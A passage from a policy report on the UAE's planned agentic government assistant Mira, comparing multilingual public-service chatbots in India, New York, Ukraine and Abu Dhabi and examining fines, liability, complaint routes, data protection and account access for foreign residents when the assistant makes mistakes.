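| Kisan e-Mitra, India | 11 | No | Over 9.5 million questions | Running |
| MyCity chatbot, New York | English at launch | No | About 2,200 questions in two months of 2025 | Closed |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Mainly Ukrainian | Yes, a few | Over 200,000 users by March 2026 | Running |
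| TAMM, Abu Dhabi | More than 90 | Yes, many | 3.8 million users of the whole platform | Running |

### India's Bhashini platform and its chatbots

The Indian government runs Bhashini, a platform that supplies speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech to other public services, so that each ministry doesn't have to build its own. In February 2026, India's Press Information Bureau reported that Bhashini covered 22 languages for voice and 36 for text, and had performed more than four billion "inferences", or single runs of an AI model. Answering one spoken question could take four inferences, one each to recognise the speech, translate it, translate the answer back and read it aloud. The number of people Bhashini has helped is therefore unknown, but far smaller than four billion.

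The 22 voice languages are probably India's 22 official ones, which include Urdu, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu, Bengali, Punjabi and Nepali. Those would cover most South Asians in the UAE. Bhashini had no recordings for some of India's smaller languages. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), a news agency report from early December, that fieldworkers collected spoken descriptions of pictures, along with translations, and used them to build a first model. State governments now run their own collection campaigns, such as Goa's for Konkani. The UAE might need similar campaigns even for Urdu, to cover how people in the Gulf mix languages.

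Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot, combined Bhashini's translation with OpenAI's language models to answer questions about public programmes. Its developers first introduced it in April 2023 in Biwan, a village in northern India. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* reported that it soon covered 10 of India's 22 official languages, but only 171 of about 20,000 government programmes, or less than 1%. Villagers could therefore ask in a familiar language about a programme that the chatbot didn't cover, although the developers presumably began with popular ones.

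The Jugalbandi chatbot used pivot translation. According to Thoughtworks, the consultancy that helped build it, information about programmes was often available only in English, and Jugalbandi translated what it found into the user's language. The City of Winnipeg's *Meet our new AI Chatbot, available to help you 24/7* describes a more limited Canadian pilot. That chatbot can communicate in 17 languages, but the web pages it returns are in English.

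Jugalbandi gave information but did not submit applications. Its developers do not appear to have published accuracy or usage figures for each language, and it is unclear how many people use the original WhatsApp version today. *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, a business-school case (Rathi and Banerjee), described Jugalbandi's reliance on other organisations' services, ChatGPT and Bhashini, as a strategic problem. It also said the team had yet to choose between staying open-source and becoming a for-profit business.

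Kisan e-Mitra is the Indian chatbot with the clearest record of use. It answers questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays landowning farmers 6,000 rupees a year. Farmers can type or speak to it. It opened in September 2023 in five languages and now offers 11, and Bhashini provides the translation. Wadhwani AI, the non-profit that improved the chatbot in 2024, lists Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu and Punjabi among the languages, but not Urdu.

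Kisan e-Mitra is much more restricted than a general chatbot. It sorts each question into one of 49 categories, such as payment status or registration, and fills in a prepared answer with details from the farmer's record. If it misunderstands a question, it may choose the wrong category, but it is unlikely to invent a payment date. A farmer who asked about a late instalment and got an answer about registration would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Mira could use the same method for questions the government already has the answer to, such as "Has my employer renewed my permit?"

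The official usage figures are hard to reconcile. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, cites government reports from April 2025 of over 20,000 questions a day and 9.2 million in total. The Press Information Bureau gave figures of over 8,000 a day and 9.3 million in total for December 2025. At 8,000 a day, the chatbot would have received nearly two million more questions in those eight months, but the total rose by only about 100,000. An apparently later answer to the Parliament of India gave the same daily figure and a total of 9.5 million. Many farmers have clearly used the chatbot, but at least one of these numbers must be out of date or count something different.

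None of the totals is broken down by language, so they don't show whether Malayalam and Odia speakers used the chatbot as much as Hindi speakers did. They also don't measure how often the answers were right. Laboratory results would probably be a poor substitute, since Josh Talks (2026), an Indian media company that helped build a speech benchmark, warned that systems with very low error rates on academic tests often perform poorly with real callers.

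A newer Indian project is closer to what Mira would do. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent that researchers developed with ARMMAN, a maternal-health charity, to fill in a form in Hindi. Health workers and mothers tried it, but its test dataset consisted of scripts recorded by paid native speakers. The researchers warned that incorrectly captured data could "delay or deny access" to care, and called for more rigorous testing and a way to confirm or correct answers before large-scale use. The project covered one language and one enrolment form, whereas Mira's first phase would involve many forms and, if the launch reports are right, many languages.

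### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using about 2,000 official web pages. The chatbot responded only to English questions "for now", according to a notice reproduced in Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023). Eric Adams, then the mayor, hoped to make it available in hundreds of languages, amNewYork reported.

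It is unclear how many languages the city's chatbot came to support. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), an online directory, listed it in more than ten, but that figure may belong to the wider MyCity portal. According to NYC Business, the portal was available in English and ten other languages, including Urdu, Bengali and Arabic.

New York City's chatbot gave wrong answers even in English. In March 2024, reporters from two newsrooms found that it told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which were illegal. It also got the minimum wage wrong, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city added a prominent warning against using the chatbot's responses as professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, THE CITY (2024) reported. That contradiction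 would be especially risky for someone who could understand the chatbot's short answer but not the warning.

The city later claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) recalculated the August 2025 figures and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The city had divided by the number of recorded prompts, while the audit used the larger number of questions people had asked. For example, if people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 930 of them, and 884 get accurate answers, then accuracy is 95% for recorded questions but only 88% for all questions.

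The same choice could hide language problems in Mira. Questions in a language the software recognises poorly would be among the most likely to go unrecorded, so a figure based only on recorded questions could look better as it left out more of the people who asked them.

The auditors and the city had a similar disagreement about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. 70 users rated an answer, and 50 of them gave a thumbs down. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. Neither figure is a good estimate of satisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating and the city's method counts everyone who left none as satisfied.

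The auditors also found that small changes in English wording affected the answers. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when they wrote "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" in lowercase could also change the result. The auditors concluded that this might disproportionately affect people who speak English as a second language. A current language model would almost certainly understand both versions, and the 2025 model may have too. The chatbot often replied that it could discuss only city government topics, so a filter meant to block unsuitable questions may have caused some of the failures. If so, Mira could have the same problem even with a much better model, particularly if its developers tested any such filter mostly on fluent Arabic and English.

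The city's reports listed "language problems" among the issues to fix, but the audit does not explain what those problems were. No one published separate accuracy tests for Urdu, Spanish or any other language.

The chatbot could not complete transactions, but families could apply for childcare assistance through a separate MyCity online form in more than ten languages. By October 2025 they had submitted 140,760 applications, and officials had found 46% of them ineligible. The auditors thought this was partly because the form did not check basic conditions such as household income and the child's age. A parent could complete the whole form in Bengali without learning that the family probably didn't qualify. Mira would need a similar check when the shop supervisor in Sharjah asks for a permit longer than his own.

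It is also unclear who benefited from the translated forms. City council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked at a hearing for the number of applications in each language, and the city's technology chief agreed to provide it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Language options for MyCity portal* (2024). The figures do not appear to be public.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

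### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Diia.AI is an assistant for Diia, the Ukrainian government's portal and app for public services. It began by guiding people through services and issuing income certificates in the chat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, says it also matches services to a person's situation. For example, if someone writes that the war has damaged their home, the assistant suggests the compensation service and explains how to upload photographs.

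By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the assistant, and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Even if each certificate went to a different person, only about 3% of users had received one. The rest may have wanted information or a service that wasn't available yet, or may have tried and failed. A government that published only the number of users would make its assistant seem to have handled much more paperwork than it had.

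*Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced in May that the assistant had moved into the phone app, where people could also get residence certificates and pay traffic fines. These are sensible services to start with. An income certificate needs almost no information from the user because the tax records already contain it, and a user who gets the wrong document can ask again, though paying the wrong fine would be harder to undo.

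razomua.media's *Million in a Week*, a critical article about the assistant, pointed out that the ministry publishes figures on reach and speed but not on errors, and has not explained how a user could appeal against a mistake. The ministry's figures also do not separate requests in Ukrainian from those in Russian, Hungarian or Romanian. Diia.AI therefore shows that a national government can let an assistant complete simple transactions for the public, but provides almost no evidence about minority languages.

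### Abu Dhabi's TAMM

TAMM is the closest comparison because it serves the same kind of population as Mira and already completes services. The emirate of Abu Dhabi opened the platform in 2018 and added an AI assistant in October 2024. Microsoft and G42, both partners in the federal FedAI platform, helped build it. TAMM brings together services from more than 30 government bodies, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2024) listed Emirates ID and passport renewals among them. It is unclear whether users can complete these renewals by talking to the assistant or must still use the app's ordinary screens.

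At first, people could speak or type to the assistant in Arabic or English. By January 2026 the government said it supported more than 90 languages and 1,150 services, according to Apolitical. That is over 100,000 combinations of language and service, far more than staff could have tested one by one in 15 months. The figure of 90 probably reflects what the underlying language models can handle in general. Urdu, Malayalam and Bengali are probably included, since each has tens of millions of speakers, but the government does not appear to have published how many people use the assistant in those languages.

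In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) also introduced AutoGov, which lets the assistant handle recurring tasks such as licence renewals and utility payments without a new request each time. This could help people with limited English or Arabic more than translation would, because they would have to understand the service only once, when setting it up. But if they misunderstood a setting, the assistant could repeat the mistake with every renewal.

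The department counted more than 630,000 conversations by June 2025. In January 2026 it reported 1.9 million service cases completed through conversational AI, 95% of requests resolved through AI and 92.5% satisfaction. It also reported 3.8 million users, but this is probably the number of accounts rather than regular users, since it is nearly the whole population of the emirate.

No independent evaluation comparable to New York's seems to exist. The 95% figure resembles one in TAMM's entry for a prize run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. TAMM won in 2025, but the public voted for the winners, so the prize is evidence of popularity more than accuracy. The overall satisfaction figure could also be high despite a serious language problem. If one respondent in 20 used a South Asian language and all of them were dissatisfied, overall satisfaction could still be 92.5%.

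Abu Dhabi has kept its service centres open alongside the TAMM app and also offers help by live video, so someone whom the assistant misunderstands can still speak to a person. This makes TAMM a better model for foreign residents than an assistant that replaced every other channel, but it also means TAMM's results do not show how people would manage with the assistant alone.

### What limits the comparison

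New York's worst answers came from MyCity, a chatbot built in 2023. The technology has improved since then, so a new assistant should make far fewer mistakes of that kind. Measurement remains a problem, however, and outsiders may find Mira harder to test than MyCity. Reporters could ask MyCity about tips and cash as often as they liked. To test a permit renewal in Mira, they would need a UAE Pass account and a real permit due for renewal.

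Mira is also meant to act on applications. A business owner who doubted the MyCity chatbot could check the law before acting, and a farmer can ask Kisan e-Mitra the same question twice without changing any record. If Mira submits an application with a mistake, someone may have to withdraw or correct it. TAMM and Diia.AI do complete transactions, but simple ones may account for much of their success rates. An assistant that reliably pays parking fines in Urdu could still mishandle an application for a family permit, which requires a certified marriage certificate and a sponsor with enough income.

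The biggest difference between these users and Mira's foreign residents is their legal position. Indian farmers and most Diia.AI users are citizens, who keep the right to live in their country whatever the assistant does. A foreign resident in the UAE can lose the right to live there if a renewal fails and nobody fixes it in time. An assistant that handled 95% of requests correctly could be a great improvement for farmers who would otherwise lose a day's earnings to visit an office. At the same accuracy, an assistant handling residence permits would make mistakes on 50 of every 1,000 requests, and the people affected would have to find and correct them before their permits ran out.

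## What happens to a foreign resident if the assistant gets something wrong?

Most mistakes by Mira would probably waste some of a foreign resident's time and perhaps lead to a fee. A mistake that left a permit unrenewed would be more serious, because the resident could then lose the right to work and, after a grace period, owe AED 50 a day. The government has made ministries responsible for their own agentic AI, but it does not appear to have published a rule on who pays when Mira gives wrong advice or submits the wrong application.

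### Fines and grace periods

Overstaying a residence, tourist or visit visa carries a fine of AED 50 a day, according to UAE Government guidance. The National (2022) reported this single rate as a cut because some visitors had paid AED 100 a day, but for foreign residents it was an increase from AED 25. The fine starts after the grace period (Khalil, 2023, *Dhs50 daily fine after expiry of residency and visit visas*).

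The length of the grace period depends on the resident. The official maximum is six months, though some press reports imply that everyone gets this long. The longest periods have gone to holders of long-term permits and employees in the most skilled jobs, while many ordinary workers have had 30 or 60 days. Envoy Global (2023), an immigration firm, warned that the six months might not cover family members or domestic workers. These residents are the most likely to depend on someone else to renew their permits.

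The table adds two other penalties that can follow from the same missed renewal.

| Problem | Who pays | Amount | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired residence permit | Usually the resident | AED 50 a day | After the grace period |
| Expired Emirates ID | Usually the resident | AED 20 a day, up to AED 1,000 | 30 days after expiry |
| Working without a work permit | Employer | AED 100,000 to AED 1 million | At once |

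The last figure dates from an August 2024 change to the labour law.

Suppose Mira wrongly tells the driver in Sharjah that his employer has renewed the permit that expires on 20 April, and he discovers the mistake on 31 July. With a grace period of 60 days, he would owe AED 3,100, made up of AED 2,100 for 42 days of overstay and the maximum fine of AED 1,000 for the identity card. With a grace period of only 30 days, he would owe AED 4,600, nearly twice his monthly pay of AED 2,500.

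Correcting a faulty application also takes time, and The National reported that ICP counts days spent requesting documents or updating information towards the fine. An application lapses if the correct documents do not arrive within 30 days, or if the applicant uploads the wrong ones more than three times. A person uploading documents by hand would rarely reach that limit, but an assistant that automatically retried after each rejection could reach it in a minute. Mira therefore needs a limit on retries, and a clerk should see the application before the last permitted attempt.

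Renewing very early doesn't give the resident much more protection. UAE Government guidance says that residents need special permission from ICP to renew one to six months before expiry because of travel. Most people therefore have about a month before expiry, plus the grace period, to notice and fix a mistake.

ICP has waived overstay fines when residents were not to blame. From March 2026 it did so for people who could not leave because of airspace closures and flight suspensions, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines and introduces 30-day grace period* (2026). When the waiver ended, those people had from 10 June to 9 July to leave or regularise their status without a fine, and did not have to apply for the extra time. ICP could do the same for a documented error by Mira, but it has not announced that it will.

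### Work, banking and family

An employee without a valid work permit can't legally work, even if the employer caused the lapse. A cautious company may send him home without pay until it fixes the problem. A less cautious one may keep him working and tell him not to mention it, which makes it harder for him to complain about anything else.

The Emirates ID expires with the residence permit, and many private services depend on it. Banks have to keep their customers' identity details up to date, and often restrict bank cards or transfers some time after the ID expires. A worker could then be unable to use the money in his account to pay the fine. Phone companies also register SIM cards to an Emirates ID and can suspend the line after the ID expires. Since Mira works on the phone and UAE Pass is tied to a phone number, a long lapse could prevent a resident from using Mira to fix the problem.

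Family members' permits normally depend on the sponsor's. If a father's permit lapses along with those of his wife and two children, the household could eventually owe AED 200 a day, or AED 6,000 over 30 days. Mira could also renew the wrong person's permit. If the shop supervisor meant to renew his wife's permit but Mira renewed his daughter's, his wife might discover the mistake at the airport. If her permit expired while she was visiting Pakistan, she would probably need a new entry permit to come back.

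### Who answers for a mistake

In May 2026 the Cabinet approved a governance framework for the agentic AI programme. Dubai Media Office quoted Sheikh Mohammed as saying it set out the roles and responsibilities of all ministries and federal entities. According to *Human-centric AI* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, the framework makes individual ministries and entities responsible, with dedicated teams to oversee the work. That suggests ICP would answer for a mistake in a residence permit, and MOHRE for one in a work permit.

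The division is less clear inside a single conversation. Mira might misunderstand the driver's Urdu, retrieve an outdated rule from the government portal and send ICP a form that is valid but wrong. ICP could fairly reply that it processed what it received. The Week listed among the programme's risks the difficulty of deciding who is accountable when an agent acts across several systems. It also reported that performance indicators measure efficiency and productivity. An agency could score well on both while regularly sending residents the wrong permit.

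Officials have made general statements about responsibility. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in a discussion of AI in lawmaking in Davos in January that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The national AI charter has 12 principles, which include human oversight as well as governance and accountability, according to KPMG's *The Future of AI Governance*. These principles are sensible, but the driver could not tell from them whether he would get his AED 2,100 back.

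In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar, a risk consultant at Konexo, proposed that every AI system have a designated owner, responsible for its performance and risks throughout its life, and that people be able to challenge decisions that AI influences. Mira's owner would ideally be a single office that compensates the resident first and then settles the cost with ICP or the software supplier.

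There is a good argument that the government should pay for Mira's mistakes. It built the assistant, invites people to rely on it and can see the records that would reveal a mistake. Bakhit, the media professor, told Al Bayan that Mira shifts responsibility for coordinating procedures from the user to the government. He meant this as a convenience, but it would be odd for the government to take over the coordination and still make users pay for errors in it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares, though that ruling has no force in the UAE.

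The government's best counter-argument would be that the user confirmed the application. UAE law recognises electronic signatures and transactions that software carries out automatically, so a request the user approved through UAE Pass would probably count as their own. This seems fair if the user approved a clear summary in Urdu, but much less fair if the summary was in English.

It is still unclear whether users will have to confirm each application. Al Bayan's launch report mentioned confirmation but did not specify who would give it. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), published in September, describes a design guide under which assistants carry out "authorised actions". The authorisation could come from the user each time, or from a rule that lets Mira renew certain permits by itself. Bin Bishr argues in *Mira is a milestone* (2026), an opinion article for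 The National, that people should control their AI agents. The government has published no firm rule requiring this for Mira, and Sheikh Mohammed, in his April announcement, praised AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention".

### Reaching a person and making a complaint

The same design guide promises human support "when needed". It would matter a great deal who decides when that is, because a user who wrongly believes that the renewal went through will not ask for help. The government has not announced which languages the support staff would speak.

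A resident can already complain in several ways. Which one applies depends on what went wrong.

| Route | Suitable for | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| 171 Tawasul | Complaints about any federal service | Arabic and English; others unconfirmed |
| ICP | Residence permits, Emirates ID and related fines | Arabic and English; phone staff may speak others |
| MOHRE | Work permits, pay and disputes with employers | About 20 by phone; Urdu also in the app |
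| Courts | Compensation, or overturning an official decision | Arabic, with some translated forms |

Mira is meant to spare people from having to know which entity provides which service, but they might still need to know this to complain about a mistake. Tawasul, the federal government's shared contact service, is the natural place to start because it takes complaints about different entities. But it would have to pass a permit problem on to ICP or MOHRE, and there appears to be no public list of the languages its phone staff speak.

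MOHRE has the strongest complaint system for workers, but it deals mainly with disputes between workers and their employers. Since January 2024 it has been able to issue binding decisions on claims of up to AED 50,000, though either side can challenge them in court. It could not order ICP to cancel a fine, but it might help if the driver's employer paid the fine and deducted it from his wages. The deduction would be an employment dispute even though Mira had caused the problem.

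How quickly ICP decides a complaint about Mira matters as much as what it decides. MOHRE generally tries to settle labour complaints within 14 days, and two weeks of overstay fines come to AED 700. If ICP took as long, a resident might do better to pay, correct the permit and argue later. Freezing the fine on the day of the complaint would remove the pressure to do so. ICP could check the facts quickly if Mira kept the original recording and gave the user a reference number, preferably by text message so they could show it to somebody else.

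Going to court would rarely make sense for a fine of AED 2,100. The driver would need Arabic documents and probably a lawyer, and would have to prove what Mira had told him. A company that lost a large contract because Mira cancelled 40 permits would have more reason to sue, and such a case might be the first to establish who is liable.

### Shared records

The case for collecting data once and sharing it is that residents would have less paperwork. In *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, Gulf News gave the example of a resident who changes jobs and might have their visa and Emirates ID updated without separate applications.

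But shared records can also spread mistakes. If Mira entered the wrong passport number in a shared record, the error could reach ICP, MOHRE and a health authority before the resident noticed, and each would have reason to trust an official digital record. Dubai Media Office reported that the Cabinet's April data policies provide for continuous data quality and safeguarding privacy. In its announcement, the office did not explain how a resident could see who had used a record or have it corrected everywhere at once.

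The main data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, would be little help. In force since January 2022, it gives people rights to see their personal data, have errors corrected and object to certain automated decisions. It covers private businesses, such as a typing centre that photocopies the driver's passport, but exempts government data and the government bodies that control or process it. ICP's and MOHRE's records, and most of what Mira does with them, therefore appear to fall outside the law.

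Other laws protect government data by punishing people who break into official systems or leak confidential records, and the AI charter includes privacy and data security among its aims. These rules mostly protect residents against hackers and dishonest staff, and do less to limit how one government body may use data that another has collected.

In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved a new federal body to bring together public data, AI and digital government, as Dubai Media Office announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Its mandate includes integrating data platforms across federal entities and proposing legislation, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. The authority could propose laws giving residents rights over government data, but those laws would limit its own main project, which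 is a reason to have somebody else review the proposals.

### Questions people may be afraid to ask

Sheikh Mohammed wrote in his launch post that Mira "knows" the user. This is convenient for a parent who wants school results, but it may worry a housekeeper whose permit lapsed five months ago. Mira could explain her options, but it belongs to the government, which could fine or deport her.

A worker might also fear that his employer could see his questions. If he does, he probably won't ask whether he can leave his job or what happens if his company reports him absent. There is no evidence that employers will have access to these conversations, but a worker whose employer already receives every official message about his permit could reasonably suspect that they will.

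Nobody has measured this hesitation for Mira, which has yet to open. In a 2018 Urban Institute survey in the United States, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided public benefits for fear of harming a future residence application. Some people avoided benefits even though the rule linking benefits to residence did not cover them. The survey figure would not apply to Mira, which will offer different services in a very different country. But people in both countries have to judge the risk without knowing exactly what officials do with their information.

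Clear promises seem to help. During the UAE's visa amnesty between September and December 2024, many people who had overstayed came forward because the government had publicly told them they could leave or regularise their status without fines. An equally plain commitment for Mira might be that ICP will not open a case because someone asked a question. Officials have talked about privacy in general but do not appear to have made this commitment.

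Another solution is to answer general questions without a sign-in. Someone could then ask in Urdu how long the grace period lasts and sign in only to check his own file. U-Ask already answers questions about services this way, so the government would lose little by keeping that option. The answers would have to be broader, though. Someone on day 31 who was told "30 to 180 days, depending on your category" still wouldn't know whether his grace period had ended.

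### Phones, accounts and helpers

Almost everyone in the UAE has a mobile phone, and most adults have a smartphone, though not necessarily a suitable one to themselves. Some workers use old models with little free storage or buy data in small amounts, and a domestic worker's employer may control when she can use her phone.

UAE Pass is the next obstacle. To register, a resident needs an Emirates ID and a phone number, and must confirm his identity with a face scan. After that, he must remember a PIN and approve sign-ins on his phone. If he changes his SIM card or loses the phone, he may have to restore access before he can ask Mira anything. Staff at a service centre could help, but a worker with one day off a week may have to wait for a day off when the centre is open.

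Voice would help people who can't read, but it is less suitable for a man who shares a bedroom with seven colleagues and wants to ask about unpaid wages. If he went outside, traffic would make his speech harder to recognise. Recorded answers that he could replay through headphones would keep his colleagues from hearing the replies, and large buttons with pictures could replace some of the speaking.

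People who can't manage any of this will ask a helper to operate Mira for them, as they do with forms now. At a typing centre or company office, the quickest way is to hand over an unlocked phone. The helper could then approve applications, sign documents and see family or medical records. Some employers may even register a worker's account with a phone number that the company controls. The employer would then receive the confirmation requests, and the worker would never see the Urdu summary, however good it was.

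Separate access for helpers would be safer. A typist could sign in with his own UAE Pass account and prepare one renewal for a customer, without access to anything else. Mira could then play the customer a summary in his language and ask for his approval. It could also message the customer whenever somebody cancelled a permit or changed his phone number, ideally at both the old number and the new one.

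The UAE Government has so far addressed access in broad terms. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* aims to guarantee equitable access to technology for all segments of society. Officials have not publicly addressed employers who control a worker's account. Such control may be harder to prevent than a translation error, because the software can't easily distinguish a manager who has the worker's phone and PIN from the worker.
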